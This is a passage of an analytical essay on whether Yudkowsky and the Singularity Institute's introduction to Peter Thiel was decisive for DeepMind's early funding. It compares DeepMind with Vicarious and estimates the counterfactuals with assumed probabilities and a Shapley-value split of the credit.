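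Musk tried to buy DeepMind himself in early 2014, saying that he wanted to keep it safe for humanity. His was the one offer that might have kept the company out of the hands of a large technology company. Much of his wealth was in Tesla and SpaceX shares, so he would have needed partners to pay for DeepMind and then for its research. Thiel was the obvious partner, but he had already lost interest. With Founders Fund behind him, Musk might have made a more convincing bid, although he would still have had trouble matching Google's computers.

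The founders gave up formal control of DeepMind when they sold it to Google. Companies House recorded on 3 February 2014 that Hassabis was no longer a director of DeepMind Technologies, though he continued to run its research.

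## Would DeepMind have been funded without the introductions?

Several people have said that the introduction to Thiel helped DeepMind, but none has explained in any detail what they think would have happened without it.

### What the participants claim

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the best-known claim in a tweet on 3 February 2023. He wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, and gave as one example that Yudkowsky "helped deepmind get funded" when AGI was far outside the range of ideas that respectable people would discuss. Smoking Robot's newsletter post *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023) reproduces the tweet.

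Altman had no part in funding DeepMind. In 2010 he was running Loopt, a location-sharing app, so he probably heard the story later from someone in Silicon Valley. He is unlikely to have heard it from Yudkowsky, who wrote in December 2022 that, as far as he could remember, the two had never met. Altman also had a reason to exaggerate. Yudkowsky was warning that companies like OpenAI would get everyone killed, and Altman could needle him by thanking him for his help. Still, Altman claimed only that Yudkowsky "helped", which would be true even if he just saved the founders a few months of searching for investors.

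Yudkowsky was there. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the Institute's president, list the introduction among the effects of its work that they now view with "ambivalence or regret". The admission is more credible because people campaigning to stop AI development gain little by saying they helped one of its leading companies get started. But it is also rather flattering, since it makes a small non-profit important to the history of AI.

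The two men don't write that DeepMind would have failed without them, and Yudkowsky was not in a position to know. The founders had no obvious reason to tell him about Gammon or about whom they planned to ask next. His regret also doesn't imply that he thinks the introduction was decisive, because people can reasonably regret helping with something that would have happened anyway.

DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprint of a New York Times profile of Yudkowsky, makes the larger claim that Google owes some of its AI success to him because of this introduction. For that to be true, Thiel's fund must have invested because of the introduction, DeepMind must have needed the fund's money, and Google must have done better in AI because it bought DeepMind. If each step were 70% likely given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be about 34%.

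Hassabis credits his chess preparation and Gammon, and retellings that rely on him often leave out Yudkowsky. He may remember best the parts he worked hardest on, but as the head of Google's AI research he also has little to gain from acknowledging a debt to someone who wants such research shut down. Mallaby's remark that there was "no plan B" suggests, by contrast, that the company badly needed Thiel. Mallaby is a careful biographer, but he is fond of Hassabis (he told Ferriss "I love Demis"), and the story is more dramatic if DeepMind nearly went unfunded than if it only faced a longer search for investors.

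Some commentators on AI safety think Yudkowsky made little difference. They argue that other people were also connecting founders with rich investors, so somebody would have made a similar match, perhaps later or less well. Others in the same circles blame their own movement for DeepMind's existence. Few of them know anything about DeepMind's fundraising that isn't public, so neither opinion adds much to the record of who invested and when.

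### The case that the introductions mattered

Very few investors in 2010 were both rich enough to fund DeepMind and willing to do so with no product expected soon. Fifty Years, a venture firm, overstates this slightly when it writes that "no one was funding AI companies" that year, since Founders Fund backed both DeepMind and an AI start-up that D. Scott Phoenix co-founded in 2010. Fifty Years was praising Phoenix as a new partner and had an interest in making his achievement look harder.

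Hassabis also got to know other investors through Thiel's fund, including Musk and probably Banister. Without the fund, he would have had to negotiate the Series B when DeepMind was almost out of money.

The usual reply is that the founders had hardly begun to look. Most of the refusals probably came from Britain, and other Californian investors besides Thiel liked difficult engineering. Tallinn found Hassabis without Thiel's help. Musk's route to DeepMind doesn't show that the company needed him either, because another investor could have bought his shares.

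This reply explains the later rounds better than the first. By 2013 several investors were interested in DeepMind, so it could replace one with another. In 2010 the founders knew of one person who might put in more than a million pounds, and they had spent months preparing to meet him. If they had been able to reach a second such investor, they would probably have spent some of that time preparing to meet that person too.

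### The case that DeepMind would have found money anyway

One can also argue that DeepMind would have been funded without the introductions. The founders had chosen Thiel before they went to San Francisco, so the Institute didn't give them the idea of asking him. Gammon's family had voted to invest. At the end of 2011, 16 months after the Summit, DeepMind began selling shares at 6.2 times the Series A price, and it is hard to see how a company that attractive could have been nearly unfundable a year earlier.

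Many founders who want Thiel as an investor never get to speak to him. Gammon's money would have paid to start DeepMind, but not for the years of research it needed.

The Series B is better evidence, but it may also have depended on Founders Fund. DeepMind still had little research to show, but Nosek was on its board. New investors could reasonably assume that his fund had asked hard questions before investing, and that he would have noticed if the work was going badly. The fund may even have bought nearly half of the new shares.

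If the fund's name and money explain most of the rise in price, then the rise is evidence that the first round mattered. Someone who thinks DeepMind was always fundable could answer that the first price was too low, but a price that low usually attracts a second bidder, and DeepMind didn't have one. Either investors who would have paid more didn't know about the company, or they became willing to pay more only after someone else had invested. In both cases, DeepMind needed a first investor to make it visible or respectable.

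The Series B is still some evidence that DeepMind could have raised money without the introductions. Investors other than Founders Fund put in at least £7.6 million. A well-known fund's backing can reassure people who are half convinced, but it is unlikely to win over someone who thinks AGI is nonsense. So at least a few investors must have been open to the idea by late 2011, and some probably were a year earlier. The founders might have found one of them without Thiel. They would have been asking for about a tenth as much money, though with much less to show.

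### Vicarious, the other AGI start-up

Vicarious, the company Phoenix founded with the neuroscientist Dileep George, offers a partial test. Like DeepMind, it was a small company trying to build intelligence from principles found in the brain. FinSMEs' *Vicarious Raises $15M in Series A Financing* (2012) dates the company's founding to February 2010, six months before the Summit. Founders Fund led Vicarious's first round from professional investors, according to The Next Web's *AI-focused Vicarious lands $15m from Dustin Moskovitz* (2012). So Thiel's fund was willing to back AGI research without, as far as anyone has reported, an introduction from the Singularity Institute.

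Phoenix didn't need an introduction, because he had worked at the fund. Good Ventures' (2012) announcement of the $15 million round describes him as a former "Entrepreneur in Residence" there. Venture firms give this title to people they expect to start a company. They let them use the office and meet the partners while they decide what to build, and usually hope to invest in the result. Phoenix had also been through Y Combinator, a well-known programme for start-ups, and George had co-founded an earlier brain-inspired AI company, Numenta, with the inventor of the PalmPilot.

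So Vicarious shows that founders could reach Thiel's fund without the Institute, but not that strangers could. Hassabis and Legg had no history with the fund and lived in a country that Thiel compared to Cambodia as a place to invest in AI. If anything, comparing the two companies suggests that the partners preferred people they already knew and that outsiders needed someone to vouch for them.

Vicarious was probably also easier to back. Good Ventures' announcement lists robotics, medical image analysis and image search as likely uses, and Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, said there that even the technologies developed along the way would be "immensely impactful". An investor who doubted AGI could still hope for a good image-recognition business. In *Strong AI Startup Raises $15M*, a 2012 LessWrong discussion, one reader doubted that Vicarious was aiming at AGI at all. Fifty Years writes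 that Phoenix founded it to pursue AGI, but investors may have cared more about image recognition.

Moskovitz matters more to the argument than Thiel because he shows that at least one other rich person was willing to fund this kind of research. He took part in the first round Founders Fund led at Vicarious, and his investment firm, Good Ventures, then led the company's $15 million round in August 2012. Hassabis might have persuaded him too. But Moskovitz led a round only after Founders Fund had done so, much as other investors paid a higher price at DeepMind once the fund was in. Vicarious is therefore evidence both that other money existed and that Thiel's fund made it easier to raise.

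Being in London was a serious problem for DeepMind when its founders were unknown, but it seems to have mattered much less once an American fund had accepted the location. DeepMind's £14.8 million Series B was larger than the $15 million (about £9.5 million) that Vicarious raised a few months later in California.

The LessWrong readers also wondered why Thiel was funding both an AGI company and an institute that warned about AGI. They guessed that he hadn't thought about it much, that he expected the Institute to solve the safety problem in time, that he saw its work as a hedge, or that he wanted shares so he could influence the company. None of them had inside information, but most of their guesses imply that Thiel made up his own mind about AI companies and didn't need the Institute to recommend them.

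The Institute's people may have helped to make Thiel interested in AGI in the first place. If so, they may have indirectly helped both DeepMind and Vicarious, and comparing the two companies can't test this.

One comparison is also a small sample, and a biased one, because AGI companies that never found money have mostly left no trace. Goertzel is a useful exception. He wanted to build AGI, had been the Institute's director of research and spoke at the same Summit as Hassabis and Legg, but Founders Fund is not known to have backed any of his companies. He had better access to Thiel's circle than they did, so access alone wasn't enough. Hassabis and Legg must have offered something that Thiel and Nosek wanted and had not found in Goertzel.

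### An estimate with assumed numbers

The numbers below are guesses, since none of this evidence gives a probability, but they show which disagreements matter. Readers can replace them with their own.

Suppose that if Hassabis and Legg had not been at the Summit, they would still have had a 50% chance of getting Thiel's fund to invest, about 12 months later than it did. If that failed, suppose they had a 50% chance of finding another lead investor, 18 months later than in reality. Otherwise they would have given up or started making a product. The results are:

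- Thiel's fund invests anyway: 50%
- another lead investor: 50% × 50% = 25%
- no lead investor: 50% × 50% = 25%

In the 75% of cases where DeepMind finds a lead investor, the average delay is (50 × 12 + 25 × 18) ÷ 75, or 14 months.

The same method works for a smaller change, in which Hassabis and Legg speak at the Summit and go to the party but Yudkowsky stays at home. They would very likely have met Thiel anyway, so the table uses an assumed 90% chance that his fund invests without delay. In the last row, the fund has no money to invest, and the founders have to find another investor.

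| What changes | Thiel's fund invests | Another lead investor | No lead investor | Average delay if funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky misses the party | 90% | 5% | 5% | 1 month |
| The founders are not at the Summit | 50% | 25% | 25% | 14 months |
| Thiel's fund has no money | 0% | 50% | 50% | 18 months |

By these guesses, DeepMind would have been twice as likely to never find a lead investor without Thiel's money as without the founders' presence at the Summit, and ten times as likely as without Yudkowsky's introduction at the party.

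The least certain number is the chance of finding another lead. We know a fair amount about Thiel's tastes, but very little about investors whom the founders never asked. Taking the middle row and changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Assumption | Range | No lead investor | Average delay if funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of another lead, if Thiel's fund doesn't invest | 10% to 90% | 45% to 5% | 13 to 15 months |
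| Chance that Thiel's fund invests anyway | 30% to 70% | 35% to 15% | 15 to 13 months |
| Delay before another lead invests | 6 to 30 months | 25% throughout | 10 to 18 months |

People who believe there was "no plan B" are in effect setting the first assumption near 10%, while those who think DeepMind was obviously fundable are setting it near 90%. Most of the disagreement about the introductions is about this number. But it hardly affects the case in which Yudkowsky misses the party, where the chance of finding no lead investor stays between 1% and 9%.

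Moskovitz was willing to fund Vicarious, Horizons was looking for companies in London by 2011, and Tallinn approached Hassabis early that year. Tallinn preferred small stakes, but he could have afforded a larger one and might have introduced Hassabis to other rich people. The chance that another investor would have led the round without Founders Fund therefore seems well above 10%. It also seems well below 90%, because none of these three is known to have led a round in an AGI company before Founders Fund had backed one. An estimate of 40% to 60% is reasonable, which leaves a 20% to 30% chance that DeepMind would never have found a lead investor if the founders had missed the Summit.

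The chance of success and the delay also affect each other. A longer search would have given the founders more time to find an investor, and the new enthusiasm for neural networks would have made that easier from late 2012. But Hassabis and Legg would have had to live on small investments or university salaries for more than two years, and one of them might have taken a job elsewhere. If the founders were stubborn enough to wait, 25% is too pessimistic. Hassabis probably was, but Legg and Suleyman are harder to judge.

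### What a delay would have cost

A 14-month delay could have mattered even though DeepMind planned to spend decades on its goal. Hassabis told Fortune (2026) that he had expected the company to have "the field to ourselves for about four or five years", and the delay would have used up roughly a quarter of that time. He said this long afterwards, and he may remember having been surer than he was because he turned out to be right. Still, large companies did start competing for neural network researchers in late 2012, so DeepMind benefited from starting before then.

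If DeepMind had been running 14 months late, then in January 2014, when Google bought it, it would have been about where it actually was in November 2012. It would have had its Series B money, but not the £24.7 million from 2013 or the Atari results that Hassabis used to raise it. Google might still have bought it for its researchers, probably at a lower price, though some of them might already have been working for Google.

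Starting later could also have let the founders keep more of their company. They sold nearly half of it in the Series A because only one fund was seriously interested. By 2013, investors were paying more for AI companies, so the introduction may have got the founders money earlier but on worse terms.

### Dividing the credit

Thiel's money and the Institute's help both contributed to the first round, but crediting each with the difference its absence would have made counts some of the credit twice. In the estimate above, the chance of finding a lead investor falls from 100% to 50% without Thiel's fund, and from 100% to 75% without the founders' place at the Summit. Those drops add up to 75 percentage points, but removing both would lower the chance by only 50 points.

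The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way round this problem in the 1950s, which is to average what each contributor adds over every possible order of arrival. If Thiel arrives first, he raises the chance from 50% to 75%, and the Institute then raises it to 100%. If the Institute arrives first, it adds nothing, assuming it has no other large investor to offer, and Thiel then adds the full 50 points. On average Thiel adds 37.5 points and the Institute 12.5, so he gets three-quarters of the credit and the Institute gets the rest.

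By the same method, Yudkowsky's share is about 5% if we count only his introduction at the party and treat the rest of the Summit as given. All these figures leave out Nosek and, more importantly, the founders. They also rest on the assumption that Thiel was certain to invest once he had met Hassabis, but he took weeks to decide.

The Institute's quarter of the credit is hard to separate from Thiel's share, because his donations helped pay for the event where the founders met him. Some of the Institute's credit arguably belongs to him, though other people also gave it money, and its staff and speakers did the work. Legg's connection with the Institute's circle went back to Webmind, and Thiel had no part in it.

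The influence also ran the other way, since Yudkowsky and the Institute may have given Thiel much of his interest in AGI. Suppose the chance of Thiel's fund backing DeepMind would have been 20% instead of 50% if the Institute had never existed. The chance of finding any lead investor would then have been 60%, and the Institute's share of the credit would rise from a quarter to two-fifths. The Institute would have earned that share almost entirely through years of talking to Thiel about AI, rather than through what anyone said to him at the party.

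Legg had suggested a similar role for the Institute in 2009. He thought it should act as a kind of venture capital company for AGI, backing several promising teams and dropping those that made no progress. The Institute, which feared what such teams might build, did not take up the idea. A year later its main donor invested about £1.4 million in Legg's team.
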